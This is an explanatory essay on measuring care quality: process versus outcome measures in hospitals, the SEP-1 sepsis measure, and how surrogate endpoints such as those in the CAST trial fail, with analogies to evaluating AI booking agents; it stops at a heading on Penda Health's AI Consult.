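### Two imaginary hospitals

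In *Detecting differences in quality of care*, Mant and Hicks (1995) applied this kind of calculation to heart attacks. Earlier research had shown that four treatments reduce deaths: aspirin, clot-dissolving drugs, beta blockers (which slow the heart) and ACE inhibitors (which lower blood pressure). Mant and Hicks assumed that 30% of patients would die without any of these treatments, and estimated that the best use of all four would reduce this to about 14%.

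They then imagined two hospitals with identical populations and 450 heart-attack patients a year each. Hospital A never uses the treatments, so its mortality is 30%. Hospital B uses them for some patients. The table shows how much data each hospital would have to collect to detect the difference at 80% power and 5% significance.

| Mortality in hospital B | Comparing deaths | Comparing use of the treatments |
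|---|---|---|
| 29% | 73 years | 4 months |
| 25% | 3 years | 27 patients, or about 3 weeks |
| 21% | 1 year | 12 patients, or under 2 weeks |

The difference between 30% and 29% mortality is one life per hundred patients, so it is well worth detecting. By the formula above, detecting it would take about 32,600 patients per hospital, or 72 years of data, which is close to their figure.

Mant and Hicks made several assumptions that favored mortality as a measure. They assumed that the two hospitals had identical patients and used identical definitions, that the effects of treatments simply add up, and that the death rate without treatment was very high. In the trials of aspirin and clot-dissolving drugs, 11% of untreated patients died. At that rate, the four treatments together would save about 5 lives per hundred patients instead of 16, and the smaller differences in mortality would take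 even longer to detect.

But their example also favors process measures, because hospital A uses none of the treatments and any use stands out against zero. Suppose instead that hospital A gives them to 60% of its patients and hospital B to about 66%, again a difference of one death per hundred. By the formula, comparing treatments would then take about two years, and comparing deaths would take more than 55. Process measures are still much faster, but "four months" is close to a best case.

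A more serious limitation, according to Mant and Hicks, was that they had counted only care with a proven effect on mortality. Survival also depends on the skill of the team that responds when a patient's heart stops and on the ability of nurses and doctors to handle complications. If such skills matter a great deal, a death rate reflects differences in care that a list of four drugs misses. In *Process versus outcome indicators in the assessment of quality of health care* (2001), Mant gave two conditions for developing an outcome measure. Variations in care must be likely to cause significant variations in the outcome, and the outcome must be common enough to reveal those variations.

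### Judging hospitals and improving them

Lilford, Brown and Nicholl (2007), in *Use of process measures to monitor the quality of clinical practice*, argue that the choice also depends on what people do with the results. Staff who want to improve their own hospital can investigate a surprising death rate and lose little if it turns out to be chance. A funder who punishes or rewards hospitals needs a measure that seldom makes a good hospital look bad. Lilford and colleagues think death rates are unsuitable for this because many things besides care affect them, and risk adjustment (statistical correction for how ill the patients were) can't fully correct for this. Lilford and Pronovost (2010) called judging hospitals by death rates "a bad idea that just won't go away" in the subtitle of a later article, *Using hospital mortality rates to judge hospital performance*.

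Judgements of hospital care based on mortality rates could often be wrong. *What is the empirical evidence that hospitals with higher-risk adjusted mortality rates* (Pitches, Mohammed and Lilford, 2007) describes a model by Hofer in which one hospital in ten gives poor care. In those hospitals, good care would have prevented 25% of deaths, compared with 5% elsewhere. Even with this large difference, high mortality identified only 35% of the poor hospitals, and about half of the hospitals it flagged were giving acceptable care. When only pneumonia deaths were counted, high mortality identified 10% of the poor hospitals, and four out of five flagged hospitals were giving acceptable care.

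Process measures also tell staff what to change. A hospital that learns it has too many deaths still has to find out why, but if it learns that patients with broken hips wait more than 24 hours for surgery, it knows where to start. Lilford and colleagues found no correlation between how well 20 British maternity units followed one standard and how well they followed others, so even a hospital with a good overall record is likely to have something to fix.

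One suggestion is to count errors per opportunity for error instead of per patient. Very ill patients need more procedures, which gives staff more chances to make a mistake, so a count per patient would penalise the hospitals that treat them. Dividing by the number of opportunities partly corrects for this. MedHarnessBench scores error recovery on a similar principle.

Some harms also appear too late for an outcome measure to be useful. If staff fail to give a rhesus-negative mother anti-D antibodies after she gives birth to a rhesus-positive baby, the harm may not appear until a later pregnancy, perhaps in another hospital.

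Lilford and colleagues would still collect outcome data. A sudden rise in infections might lead investigators to a contaminated water supply that nobody had thought to put on a checklist. They suggest investigating any hospital whose outcomes are three or more standard deviations from the average. They also believe the public has a right to see the figures, with a warning about their limitations.

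### What the hospital data show

If process measures record good care and good care saves lives, hospitals with better process scores should have fewer deaths. *Hospital quality for acute myocardial infarction* (2006), by Bradley and colleagues, tested this in 962 American hospitals. The process measures included the use of aspirin, beta blockers and ACE inhibitors, advice to quit smoking, and the time before doctors restored blood flow to the heart. The outcome measure was the share of each hospital's heart-attack patients who died within 30 days, adjusted for risk.

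Some of the process measures correlated with mortality, but together they explained only 6.0% of the variation in mortality between hospitals, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.24. Predicting a hospital's death rate from its process scores would be only slightly more accurate than guessing the average.

Werner and Bradlow found a similar result the same year across 3,657 hospitals. Hospitals at the 75th percentile on ten process measures had only slightly lower mortality than those at the 25th, according to Patient Care Online's *Hospital Compare Web Site May Mislead Consumers*.

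Pitches and colleagues reviewed 36 earlier studies of heart attacks, strokes, surgery, intensive care and other fields, which contained 51 comparisons between quality of care and risk-adjusted mortality. Better care went with lower mortality in 26 comparisons and with higher mortality in 9, and the other 16 showed no relationship. Three of the 26 would have shown no relationship without a single unusual hospital.

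This count gives small and large studies equal weight, and several of the studies reused the same data. But if there were no relationship, about as many results should be reversed as in the expected direction, and 26 were in the expected direction while 9 were reversed. The counts suggest a real but weak relationship that many studies were too small or too badly confounded to find. Pitches and colleagues also conclude that quality of care is only weakly associated with hospital mortality.

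Later European studies have not made the picture much clearer. *Hospital quality measures* (Ngantcha, Le-Pogam and colleagues, 2017) compared five process measures with mortality in French hospitals and found a relationship for two, the quality of anaesthetic records and whether staff recorded the patient's weight within two days of admission. In the paper's model, a hospital that always recorded weight had about half the 60-day mortality of one that never did. Recording weight can hardly save that many lives, so hospitals that do it reliably are probably also careful about other things that nobody measured.

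The French researchers found no relationship between mortality and the prescription of four recommended drugs after a heart attack, the measure with perhaps the best support from trials. This is weak evidence against the drugs because only 304 hospitals had a score, each based on about 60 patient records, and the estimate was compatible with anything from a small reduction in mortality to a very large increase. In the Netherlands, *On the correlation between outcome indicators and the structure and process indicators* reports that 13.2% of the relationships tested across hospitals were significant, with no consistent direction.

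The strongest relationship between process and outcome measures comes from a British register. In *Performance of hospitals according to the ESC ACCA quality indicators*, Bebb, Hall and colleagues (2017) studied 118,075 heart-attack patients in 211 hospitals in England and Wales. Eleven of the 16 quality indicators they could calculate were associated with lower 30-day mortality. Patients who received at least 80% of the care they were eligible for had 0.04 times the odds of death of patients who received none of it.

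That figure is too good to be the effect of the care. Even Mant and Hicks's generous estimate, a fall in mortality from 30% to 14%, gives an odds ratio of 0.38. Early deaths are a more likely explanation than the better heart attack treatments doctors have now. Several of the indicators concern drugs that patients receive when they leave hospital, which a patient who dies on the first day cannot receive. Poor care may therefore look deadly partly because early death prevents complete care. The paper is also inconsistent about risk adjustment, describing the mortality as adjusted in the abstract but as crude in the caption to the main chart.

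Bebb and colleagues compared patients who received more or less care, while Bradley and colleagues compared hospitals. Care varied far more than mortality across the British hospitals. In the middle half of hospitals, the share of eligible patients who had an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries within 72 hours ranged from 39% to 73%, while adjusted mortality ranged from 5.4% to 7.9%.

### Why a proven treatment can explain so little

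Beta blockers are the clearest example. *Challenges in Assessing the Process–Outcome Link in Practice* (Parast, Doyle and colleagues, 2015) cites trials with more than 20,000 patients in which these drugs reduced mortality after a heart attack by 1.2 percentage points. A trial in effect compares giving the drug to everybody with giving it to nobody, but hospitals differ much less. In 2004, an American hospital at the 25th percentile gave beta blockers to 87% of its patients at discharge, and one at the 75th percentile gave them to 97%. The expected difference in mortality between the two hospitals is therefore a tenth of 1.2 percentage points, or 0.12 points.

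If about 10% of patients die, the sample-size formula gives roughly 975,000 patients as the number each hospital would need to show such a difference. At 450 heart attacks a year, that would take more than two thousand years. A researcher who found no difference between these two hospitals would therefore learn almost nothing about beta blockers.

The problem gets worse as care improves, which researchers call a ceiling effect. Parast and colleagues take 10,000 patients, 10% of whom would die without a treatment, and calculate the smallest reduction in deaths that a study could reliably detect. If half of the patients receive the treatment, the smallest detectable reduction is 1.6 percentage points. If 99% receive it, only 100 untreated patients remain for comparison, and the figure rises to 6.8 points. Most trials find reductions of less than 5 points.

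Those last 100 patients are also likely to be unusual, because some will have had a bad reaction to the drug before or be too frail for it. A British payment scheme lets family doctors exclude patients for whom a treatment would be wrong, and in one study the median exclusion rate was 5.3%. If American patients are similar, most of the untreated patients in a hospital that treats 95% may be people who shouldn't get the drug.

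Component tests of agents show the same ceiling effect. If six vendors sell booking agents that all pick the right tool in 95–97% of cases, tool choice will explain very little of the difference in how many patients get treated in time. Tool choice still matters, since an agent that picked tools at random would book nobody. An evaluator can show this by including a deliberately bad agent in the comparison, but a hospital researcher can't deliberately give patients bad care.

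Chance further weakens the correlation. Suppose true heart-attack mortality averages 7% and differs between hospitals with a standard deviation of one percentage point. If each hospital treats 300 patients, chance alone gives its observed rate a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. Only about a third of the variation in observed rates then reflects real differences, so even a perfect measure of everything that affects survival could explain no more than a third. With a limit like this, the 6% explained would be about a fifth of the variation that reflects real differences, which is more than 6% suggests but still leaves most of that variation unexplained.

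Much of the rest is probably care that nobody recorded. A list of drugs leaves out the vigilance of nurses, an example from Pitches and colleagues, and how quickly staff notice that a patient is getting worse. Differences between patients that the risk adjustment missed also account for some of it.

Finally, a relationship across hospitals can differ from the relationship across patients, and assuming they are the same is called the ecological fallacy. Suppose a drug prevents a fifth of deaths in each of two hospitals.

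| | Hospital C, milder cases | Hospital D, severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who get the drug | 60% | 90% |
| Mortality with the drug | 8% | 16% |
| Mortality without the drug | 10% | 20% |
| Overall mortality | 8.8% | 16.4% |

Hospital D uses the drug more and has nearly twice the mortality. A researcher who saw only the first and last rows might conclude that the drug kills people. Risk adjustment would correct the error if the records included the severity of each case.

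Hofstede, van Bodegom-Vos and colleagues found such reversals in real data. They compared ten relationships across hospitals and across patients. Seven differed between the two levels, and two of those seven had opposite directions. In one of the two, the relationship was negative among the patients of every hospital but positive across hospitals, because hospitals differed so much in how long they kept patients.

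A weak correlation between hospitals' process and outcome scores is therefore poor evidence that a treatment doesn't work, and Parast and colleagues argue that one observational study should not outweigh a series of trials. The correlation is much better evidence that patients who choose a hospital by its process scores shouldn't expect a noticeably better chance of survival, and that regulators can't substitute one kind of score for the other.

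### The American sepsis measure

Trials had established the value of beta blockers when regulators began to count prescriptions. The evidence is much weaker for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that kills more than 350,000 people a year in the United States. Since 2015 Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, has made hospitals report a process measure called SEP-1. Within three hours, staff must measure lactate (a substance in the blood that rises in severe illness), take blood cultures and start antibiotics. They must also give a large volume of fluid to patients with low blood pressure or very high lactate. Some patients need further steps within six hours. A case fails the measure if staff miss any required step.

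In 2023 Medicare announced that SEP-1 scores would affect what it pays hospitals. Later that year the Infectious Diseases Society of America and five other professional organisations recommended replacing SEP-1 with outcome measures, so the disagreement of 1974 continues.

*The Effect of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance* (Ford, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 17 studies of SEP-1, none of them randomized. Of the 12 that examined whether compliance was associated with lower mortality, five found a benefit, at least for some patients, and seven found none. The other five compared mortality before and after hospitals adopted SEP-1, and only one found an improvement. Ford and colleagues judged that no study had a low risk of bias.

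Two of the largest studies each covered about 250,000 Medicare patients. One compared patients and found that mortality was 5.7 percentage points lower among those who received the full set of steps. The other compared 537 hospitals by compliance rate and found no relationship with mortality. The results are consistent with SEP-1 working but hospitals differing too little for the effect to show, or with SEP-1 doing nothing and doctors finding it easier to complete the steps for patients who were going to survive anyway.

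*Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes* (Rhee, Train and colleagues, 2025) found evidence for the second explanation. Clinicians read the full records of 590 sepsis patients in four teaching hospitals. Patients whose care failed SEP-1 were more likely to be confused, to have no fever, and to have another acute illness at the same time. These features all make sepsis harder to recognise and treat quickly, and some also make death more likely.

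At first, compliant care seemed to protect patients, with an odds ratio for death of 0.60. The apparent benefit shrank as Rhee and colleagues adjusted for more of the differences between patients:

| Adjusted for | Odds ratio for death with compliant care |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 |
| Age, other illnesses and similar characteristics | 0.71 |
| The above and the source of infection | 0.71 |
| The above and severity of illness | 0.86 |
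| The above and the complexity of the case | 1.08 |

An odds ratio of 1 means no relationship. The last estimate has a 95% confidence interval from 0.61 to 1.91, so the study can't exclude a worthwhile benefit or a serious harm. It does show that a large apparent benefit can disappear once somebody reads the records closely. Most earlier studies relied on billing codes and electronic data that don't contain the details a close reading finds.

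A randomized trial avoids this problem. One now exists, although it tested feedback to doctors rather than the SEP-1 steps themselves. In *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, Boussina, Allison and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 66 emergency doctors in San Diego to two groups. For the first group, a small language model checked each sepsis patient's record against SEP-1 at discharge, and the doctor then received an email about what had gone right or wrong. The second group received the usual feedback, which came months later and covered only a sample of cases. Compliance was 82.9% in the first group and 70.1% in the second. Mortality did not differ significantly between the groups.

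The trial enrolled 301 patients because its designers calculated that about 300 would be enough to detect a 15-point rise in compliance. It was not designed to detect a difference in deaths. If 13.7% of patients die, as in Rhee and colleagues' hospitals, detecting a fall to 12.7% would take about 18,000 patients in each group. The trial's failure to find an effect on mortality is therefore uninformative. The rise in compliance is also hard to interpret, because most of it came from the requirement for fluids, which a doctor can also meet by writing down a good reason for giving less. Boussina and colleagues accept that some of the improvement may be in paperwork rather than treatment.

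Medicare has moved somewhat towards outcome measures. The American College of Cardiology's *CMS Releases 2027 IPPS Final Rule* (2026) reports that Medicare is retiring several older process measures. Its mortality measures will cover a shorter period of two years, but will add patients in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare. The shorter period makes the results more current but leaves fewer deaths to compare, which the added patients partly offset.

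According to the American Hospital Association, Medicare has also adopted a measure of how often patients return to hospital after sepsis. Deaths from sepsis are common enough to meet one of Mant's two conditions for an outcome measure. The other condition is that differences in care must noticeably change the outcome, and the studies of SEP-1 have not established that the steps it requires do so.

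## Surrogate endpoints and how they fail

Regulators who count the steps in SEP-1 assume that completing them saves lives. Drug researchers make a similar assumption when they measure a surrogate endpoint, which is quicker, cheaper or easier to observe than the outcome itself. Blood pressure can stand in for strokes, and tumour growth for death from cancer. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that 20–78% of randomized trials use a surrogate as their main measure, depending on the field and the definition.

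### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s, cardiologists knew that heart attack survivors with frequent premature beats (extra heartbeats that start out of rhythm in the heart's lower chambers) had an unusually high risk of sudden death. Drugs could suppress the extra beats, so doctors reasoned that the drugs should also prevent the deaths. According to NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018), many doctors were so confident of this that they thought it unethical to test the drugs against a placebo. In 1989, manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking encainide or flecainide, two of these drugs (Maloney, *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 1989).

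The trial, known as CAST, began in 1987. It accepted patients who had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, had at least six premature beats an hour, and had few or no symptoms from them. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (American College of Cardiology, 2010) adds that investigators excluded anyone whose arrhythmia had caused fainting.

Every patient first tried the drugs openly while a portable monitor recorded the heartbeat. Encainide, flecainide or moricizine suppressed premature beats in 1,727 of 2,309 patients. Only these patients entered the main trial, in which investigators randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo without telling patients or doctors which. The surrogate had therefore already improved in everyone who would receive a drug, so a failure to suppress the beats could not explain a bad result.

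In April 1989 the investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide, after patients had spent an average of ten months in the trial. The table lists the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) separately from the final analysis, which Journal Watch (1991), a digest of medical research, summarised.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| 1989: deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 of 730 (4.5%) | 9 of 725 (1.2%) |
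| 1989: deaths from any cause | 56 of 730 (7.7%) | 22 of 725 (3.0%) |
| 1991: deaths from any cause | 63 of 755 (8.3%) | 26 of 743 (3.5%) |

In the 1989 figures, patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), or about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The investigators kept testing moricizine but stopped that part early too, in August 1991, because of excess deaths, according to the trial record on Veeva's website.

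Nobody knew exactly how the drugs killed patients. Maloney suggested that they could turn harmless extra beats into a lethal rhythm, or make the heart more likely to lose its rhythm when it was short of blood. The trial had not studied patients with immediately life-threatening arrhythmias, so it left open whether the drugs helped them. But it refuted the reasoning for prescribing the drugs to so many people with mild arrhythmias.

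### Prentice's criteria

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice formally defined a valid surrogate. Under his definition, a test of whether a treatment changes the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it changes the true outcome (Weir and Taylor, 2022, *Informed decision‐making*).

Let *T* be the true outcome, *S* the surrogate and *Z* the treatment a patient receives. DeMets, in *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes*, gives two conditions:

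- *P*(*T* | *S*) ≠ *P*(*T*). The surrogate carries information about the outcome, so knowing how many premature beats a patient has changes the estimate of that patient's risk of death.
- *P*(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = *P*(*T* | *S*). Once the surrogate's value is known, the treatment gives no further information about the outcome. Patients with equally few premature beats would have the same risk of death whether or not they took a drug.

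The equality is much harder to satisfy, because it requires the treatment's whole effect on the outcome to pass through the surrogate. In CAST, premature beats predicted death, but the equality can't have held, because the drugs reduced premature beats without reducing deaths.

Weir and Taylor list a further condition, that any effect on the surrogate must change the average risk of the true outcome. This follows from the other two conditions if the surrogate is simply present or absent, but it may not if the surrogate is measured on a scale. A drug might then raise the surrogate in some patients and lower it in others so that the effects on survival cancel out.

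The criteria are strict and also difficult to apply. Randomization makes the treatment groups comparable at the start, but the surrogate is measured later, and patients with the same surrogate value may differ in other ways. Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023) note in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* that such confounding can distort a test of the equality even in a randomized trial. The criteria are still useful because they make clear that prediction alone is not enough.

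### Four causal pathways to failure

Fleming and DeMets's *Surrogate end points in clinical trials* (1996) describes four ways in which a surrogate can fail.

The surrogate may lie outside the causal path from the disease to the outcome. Pregnant women with HIV are more likely to infect their babies if they have a low count of CD4 cells, a type of white blood cell. The amount of virus in the mother's body drives both the low count and the infections. Fleming and Powers (2012), in *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, point out that giving interleukin-2 late in pregnancy to raise the count would not lower the risk to the baby. The tidiness of a booking agent's notes could be a misleading surrogate for the same reason. If complete referrals lead to both tidy notes and correct urgency grades, instructing the agent to write tidier notes won't improve the grades.

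A surrogate can also fail when a disease acts through several paths and the treatment affects only the one that includes the surrogate. In a Swedish trial of whooping-cough vaccines, SmithKline Beecham's vaccine produced stronger responses than Aventis Pasteur's on two leading antibody measures, but it reduced cases by 58%, compared with 85% for Aventis Pasteur's. Fleming and Powers think the Aventis Pasteur vaccine most likely did better because it also triggered immune responses to other parts of the bacterium. Similarly, more accurate booking forms will help few patients if most delays come from a shortage of clinic slots.

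A treatment can also work without changing the surrogate, so judging it by the surrogate makes it look useless. Researchers planning a trial of interferon gamma for children with chronic granulomatous disease, an immune disorder, considered measuring how well the children's cells killed bacteria, which would have spared half the children a long course of placebo injections. They decided to count serious infections instead, and the drug cut these by 70% with no detectable effect on bacterial killing. Similarly, a booking agent that starts sending reminders might raise attendance without improving the booking forms.

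The fourth possibility is that the treatment has effects unrelated to the disease process, as the drugs in CAST probably did. Torcetrapib, a drug for heart disease, improved patients' cholesterol levels, but researchers stopped its trial early because more patients were dying with the drug than without it. Statins had made cholesterol a credible surrogate, but torcetrapib also raised blood pressure. In a talk summarized in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011), Thomas Fleming used this case to warn against "bridging", or carrying a surrogate over from one kind of drug to another.

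Even when a surrogate is on the right causal path, it may be unclear how large or early a change has to be to affect the outcome. After a heart attack, the clot-dissolving drug reteplase restored good blood flow within an hour in 51% of patients, compared with 37% for the older drug alteplase. In a later trial of 15,000 patients, mortality was practically the same, at 7.43% with reteplase and 7.22% with alteplase. Researchers looked again at the blood-flow data and noticed that reteplase had been behind at 30 minutes, with 27% against alteplase's 39%. Alteplase's early lead may have mattered more than reteplase's later one, but researchers couldn't determine this from the surrogate alone.

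### Why correlation is not enough

A surrogate can correlate strongly with better outcomes across patients even when a treatment that improves the surrogate harms them. The Normal Hematocrit Trial tested two doses of a drug for anaemia in 1,233 patients with kidney failure. The surrogate was hematocrit, the proportion of blood that is red cells. Across patients in both groups, each 10-point increase in hematocrit was associated with a 30% lower risk of death.

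The high dose raised hematocrit by nearly 10 points more than the standard dose, so the correlation suggested that deaths would fall by at least a quarter. Instead, the rate of death or heart attack was 30% higher. Fleming and Powers attribute this partly to blood clots, a side effect that hematocrit doesn't measure.

Patients with higher hematocrit did better, but this correlation didn't show what would happen if doctors raised everybody's hematocrit. Healthier patients may both respond better to the drug and live longer. Fleming and Powers raise the same doubt about tumour shrinkage. Cancer patients whose tumours shrink live longer than other patients, but this may be because they were stronger to begin with.

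The same problem arises with agents. If runs with correct forms usually end in a timely visit, that may be because simple referrals are easy both to record and to schedule. Giving identical referrals to both versions of an agent shows only how the update changes the forms, not whether correct forms make timely visits more likely.

### The surrogate paradox in a booking agent

A surrogate paradox occurs when better surrogate values are associated with better outcomes and a treatment improves the surrogate, but the treatment makes the outcome worse.

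Suppose the booking agent fills in a correct form in 70% of runs. Patients are seen on time in 80% of runs with a correct form and in 40% of the others. An update raises the share of correct forms to 85% but slows every run. By the time the agent reaches the calendar, other people have taken some of the early slots, so the on-time rate falls by 10 percentage points both for runs with a correct form and for those without one.

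| | Before the update | Predicted from the forms | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a correct form | 70% | 85% | 85% |
| Seen on time with a correct form | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Seen on time without one | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| Seen on time overall | 68% | 74% | 64% |

Each overall figure is a weighted average:

- Before: 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.68
- Predicted: 0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.74
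- Actual: 0.85 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.64

The update raises the share of correct forms by 15 points, and a correct form has a 40-point advantage, so better forms add 6 points (0.15 × 0.40). The delay subtracts 10 points, for a net loss of 4. If the delay had subtracted less than 6 points, the update would have helped patients, though less than one would expect from the forms alone.

Checking the correlation again after the update would not reveal the problem, because patients with correct forms are still 40 percentage points more likely to get a timely visit than the rest. Prentice's equality fails because a patient with a correct form has an 80% chance of a timely visit under the old version and a 70% chance under the new one. To detect this, the evaluator has to compare the rates of timely visits under the two versions.

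Shafie Khorassani and colleagues describe three causes of the paradox. One is a harmful direct effect, like this delay. Another is confounding between the surrogate and the outcome. The third is that a treatment can improve the surrogate in some patients and affect the outcome in others. Suppose that, among 100 patients, an update corrects the forms of 20 who would have been seen on time anyway and spoils the forms of 5 who then miss their slots. The agent now produces 15 more correct forms, but 5 fewer patients are seen on time.

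### Validation across many trials

Because one trial can't show that a surrogate will work for the next treatment, statisticians compare many. For each randomized trial *i*, they estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate, Δ*S*ᵢ, and its effect on the true outcome, Δ*T*ᵢ. They then ask how well one predicts the other:

Δ*T*ᵢ = α + βΔ*S*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ

For a good surrogate, α is zero, the slope β is not zero, and the errors *e*ᵢ are small. When α is zero, a treatment that leaves the surrogate unchanged should on average leave the outcome unchanged. A common summary is the trial-level *R*², the share of the variation in effects on the outcome that is explained by effects on the surrogate. Each trial is one point in this analysis, however many patients it has.

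Statisticians can also calculate a surrogate threshold effect, the smallest improvement in the surrogate that predicts some benefit in the outcome. Suppose a hospital group has tested many updates to its booking agent and found that each one-point rise in correct forms brings a 0.4-point rise in timely visits. If the prediction for a new update is uncertain by 4 points either way, the update must raise correct forms by more than 10 points before the group can be confident of any benefit.

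The update in the example above would clear this threshold. Its 15-point gain predicts that timely visits will rise by 2 to 10 points, but they actually fall by 4. This could happen if the earlier updates all ran at about the same speed, because the group's data would then contain no information about a slow one. Validation therefore makes a paradox less likely for similar changes but does not rule it out.

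Blood pressure is among the best-validated surrogates, but it is valid only for some outcomes. Fleming and Powers describe an analysis of trials with 500,000 patients in total. The analysis examined several classes of drug separately in case their side effects differed. Changes in blood pressure predicted effects on strokes very well, effects on heart attacks less well, and effects on heart failure poorly.

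### Progression-free survival in two cancers

Progression-free survival is the time until a patient's cancer grows or the patient dies. In *Progression-free survival is a surrogate for survival in advanced colorectal cancer*, Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues (2007) compared it with overall survival in ten trials. They expressed each treatment's effect as a hazard ratio, the rate of an event with the treatment divided by the rate without it. The correlation between effects on the two measures was 0.99. They also predicted the survival results of three further trials, and the actual results fell within the predicted ranges.

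Burzykowski, Buyse and colleagues (2008) did a similar analysis for breast cancer in *Evaluation of Tumor Response, Disease Control, Progression-Free Survival, and Time to Progression*. They found a moderate correlation between the two measures across patients but a much weaker one between treatment effects on them.

| | Colorectal cancer, 2007 | Breast cancer, 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 10 | 11 |
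| Patients | 3,089 | 3,953 |
| Correlation across patients | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Correlation between treatment effects | 0.99 | 0.48 |

The estimate of 0.48 is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from −0.34 to above 1. One reason is that the breast cancer treatments hardly differed in their effect on survival, which left little for the surrogate to predict. The study therefore failed to validate progression-free survival as a surrogate in breast cancer, but didn't prove it useless. The Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025) gives an example of the danger of relying on it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved bevacizumab for breast cancer based on progression-free survival, and the approval ended after later studies found no effect on overall survival.

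The colorectal correlation of 0.99 also depended heavily on one trial. Without it, the correlation fell to 0.74, with an interval from 0.44 to above 1. Germany's agency for evaluating treatments considers a surrogate highly reliable only if the lower end of this interval is at least 0.85, a standard that progression-free survival no longer met without that trial.

After treatment changed, Shi, de Gramont and colleagues (2015), in *Individual Patient Data Analysis of Progression-Free Survival Versus Overall Survival*, examined 22 newer colorectal trials with 16,762 patients. The trial-level *R*² was about 0.5, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.7. A treatment had to cut the rate of progression or death by 43% to predict longer survival, compared with 23% in the older trials. Patients in the newer trials typically lived longer after their cancer progressed, and most received further treatments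 in that time, which also affected how long they survived.

*Proxy Praxis* still calls progression-free survival highly predictive in advanced colorectal cancer, but the newer trials support a more modest claim. Shi and colleagues still recommend it as the main measure for first treatments because it detects a drug's direct effect on the cancer. Their recommendation is reasonable if doctors want to know whether a drug delays the cancer, but the measure doesn't show how much longer patients will live.

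The reliability of bone density as a surrogate for fractures also depends on the treatment. It works for most osteoporosis drugs, and in December 2025 the FDA accepted it for use in trials of them. But it would have been misleading for fluoride. In a 1990 trial of 202 women that DeMets describes, fluoride increased bone density in the spine by 35%, but the women who took it had 72 fractures outside the spine, compared with 24 in the placebo group.

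### What surrogates save, and at what cost

The case for surrogates is strong when the true outcome takes years to appear. Trials can be smaller and shorter, companies learn sooner which drugs fail, and patients get effective drugs earlier. The FDA introduced its accelerated approval rules in 1992 in response to the AIDS epidemic, when patients would clearly have died during the wait for complete survival data.

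Shorter trials can also change which drugs companies try to develop. According to the Institute for Progress, one study estimated that bringing a drug to market a year sooner raises investment in research by 7–23%. Without surrogates, companies have less reason to work on diseases that progress slowly, because much of a drug's patent term may pass before its trial ends.

However, smaller and shorter trials are less likely to detect rare or delayed harms, and they may exaggerate benefits. Weir and Taylor cite a comparison of 185 trials in which those that used surrogate endpoints found effects 28–48% larger, on average, than those that used outcomes that matter directly to patients. The trials tested different treatments, so the surrogates may not explain all of this difference.

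Regulators often accept surrogates with little validation. In a review of 194 cancer drug authorisations that the FDA based on surrogates, 61% had no documented correlation between the surrogate and mortality, and 5% had a consistently high correlation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* points out that the FDA's public list contains more than 200 surrogates but doesn't state how strong the evidence for each one is.

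In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease because it reduced amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Large trials had already shown that clearing amyloid did not reliably slow mental decline. The drug's list price was $56,000 a year, and its maker later withdrew it.

Fleming said in his talk that "surrogates tend to work best where you need them the least". His example was early colon cancer, where recurrence predicts death well but occurs so late that measuring it saves little time. Likewise, a confirmed slot predicts a timely visit better than a correct form does, but the evaluator has to run more of the system to observe it.

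### What validation would demand for agents

To validate correct forms as a surrogate for timely visits, a hospital group would need to randomize patients between versions of the agent for many updates, and measure both the forms and the visits each time. Some updates would also have to noticeably help or harm patients, because if all the updates had nearly the same effect on visits, the result would be as inconclusive as the breast cancer study's.

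To meet the German standard, the lower end of the interval must reach 0.85. By the usual approximation, this takes about 15 updates if the observed correlation between effects is 0.95, and about 86 if it is 0.90. These figures assume that the group measures every effect without error. Even detecting a rise in timely visits from 68% to 74% takes about 890 patients per version, so 15 comparisons would involve roughly 27,000 patients.

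That is feasible for a large company whose agent makes thousands of bookings a day, but much less so for one hospital. Several hospitals could pool their results, but they would have to agree on what counts as a correct form and a timely visit. Vendors might not want to share their data or pay for validation that also helps their competitors. Drug companies face similar incentives, and the effort to qualify bone density lasted from 2013 to 2025 even though the trials already existed.

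Developers replace models and harnesses much faster than that. A validation based on last year's updates may not cover a new model that takes more steps, contacts patients directly or uses a different calendar tool, because each of these changes could affect patients without affecting the forms. Some AI tools in hospitals have improved an intermediate measure without a detectable benefit to patients. An evaluator can still use correct forms to reject bad updates quickly, and monitor speed and cancelled slots for side effects, but should measure visits again whenever an update might affect them other than through the forms.

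## Trials of AI systems in use

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, uses an AI tool called AI Consult. Most Penda patients see a clinical officer, a health worker with a three-year diploma who diagnoses and prescribes without a doctor. AI Consult sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and displays the model's comments. Three studies of the tool measured the quality of the advice, the errors in the officers' notes, and what happened to the patients.

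### AI Consult: the advice and the notes

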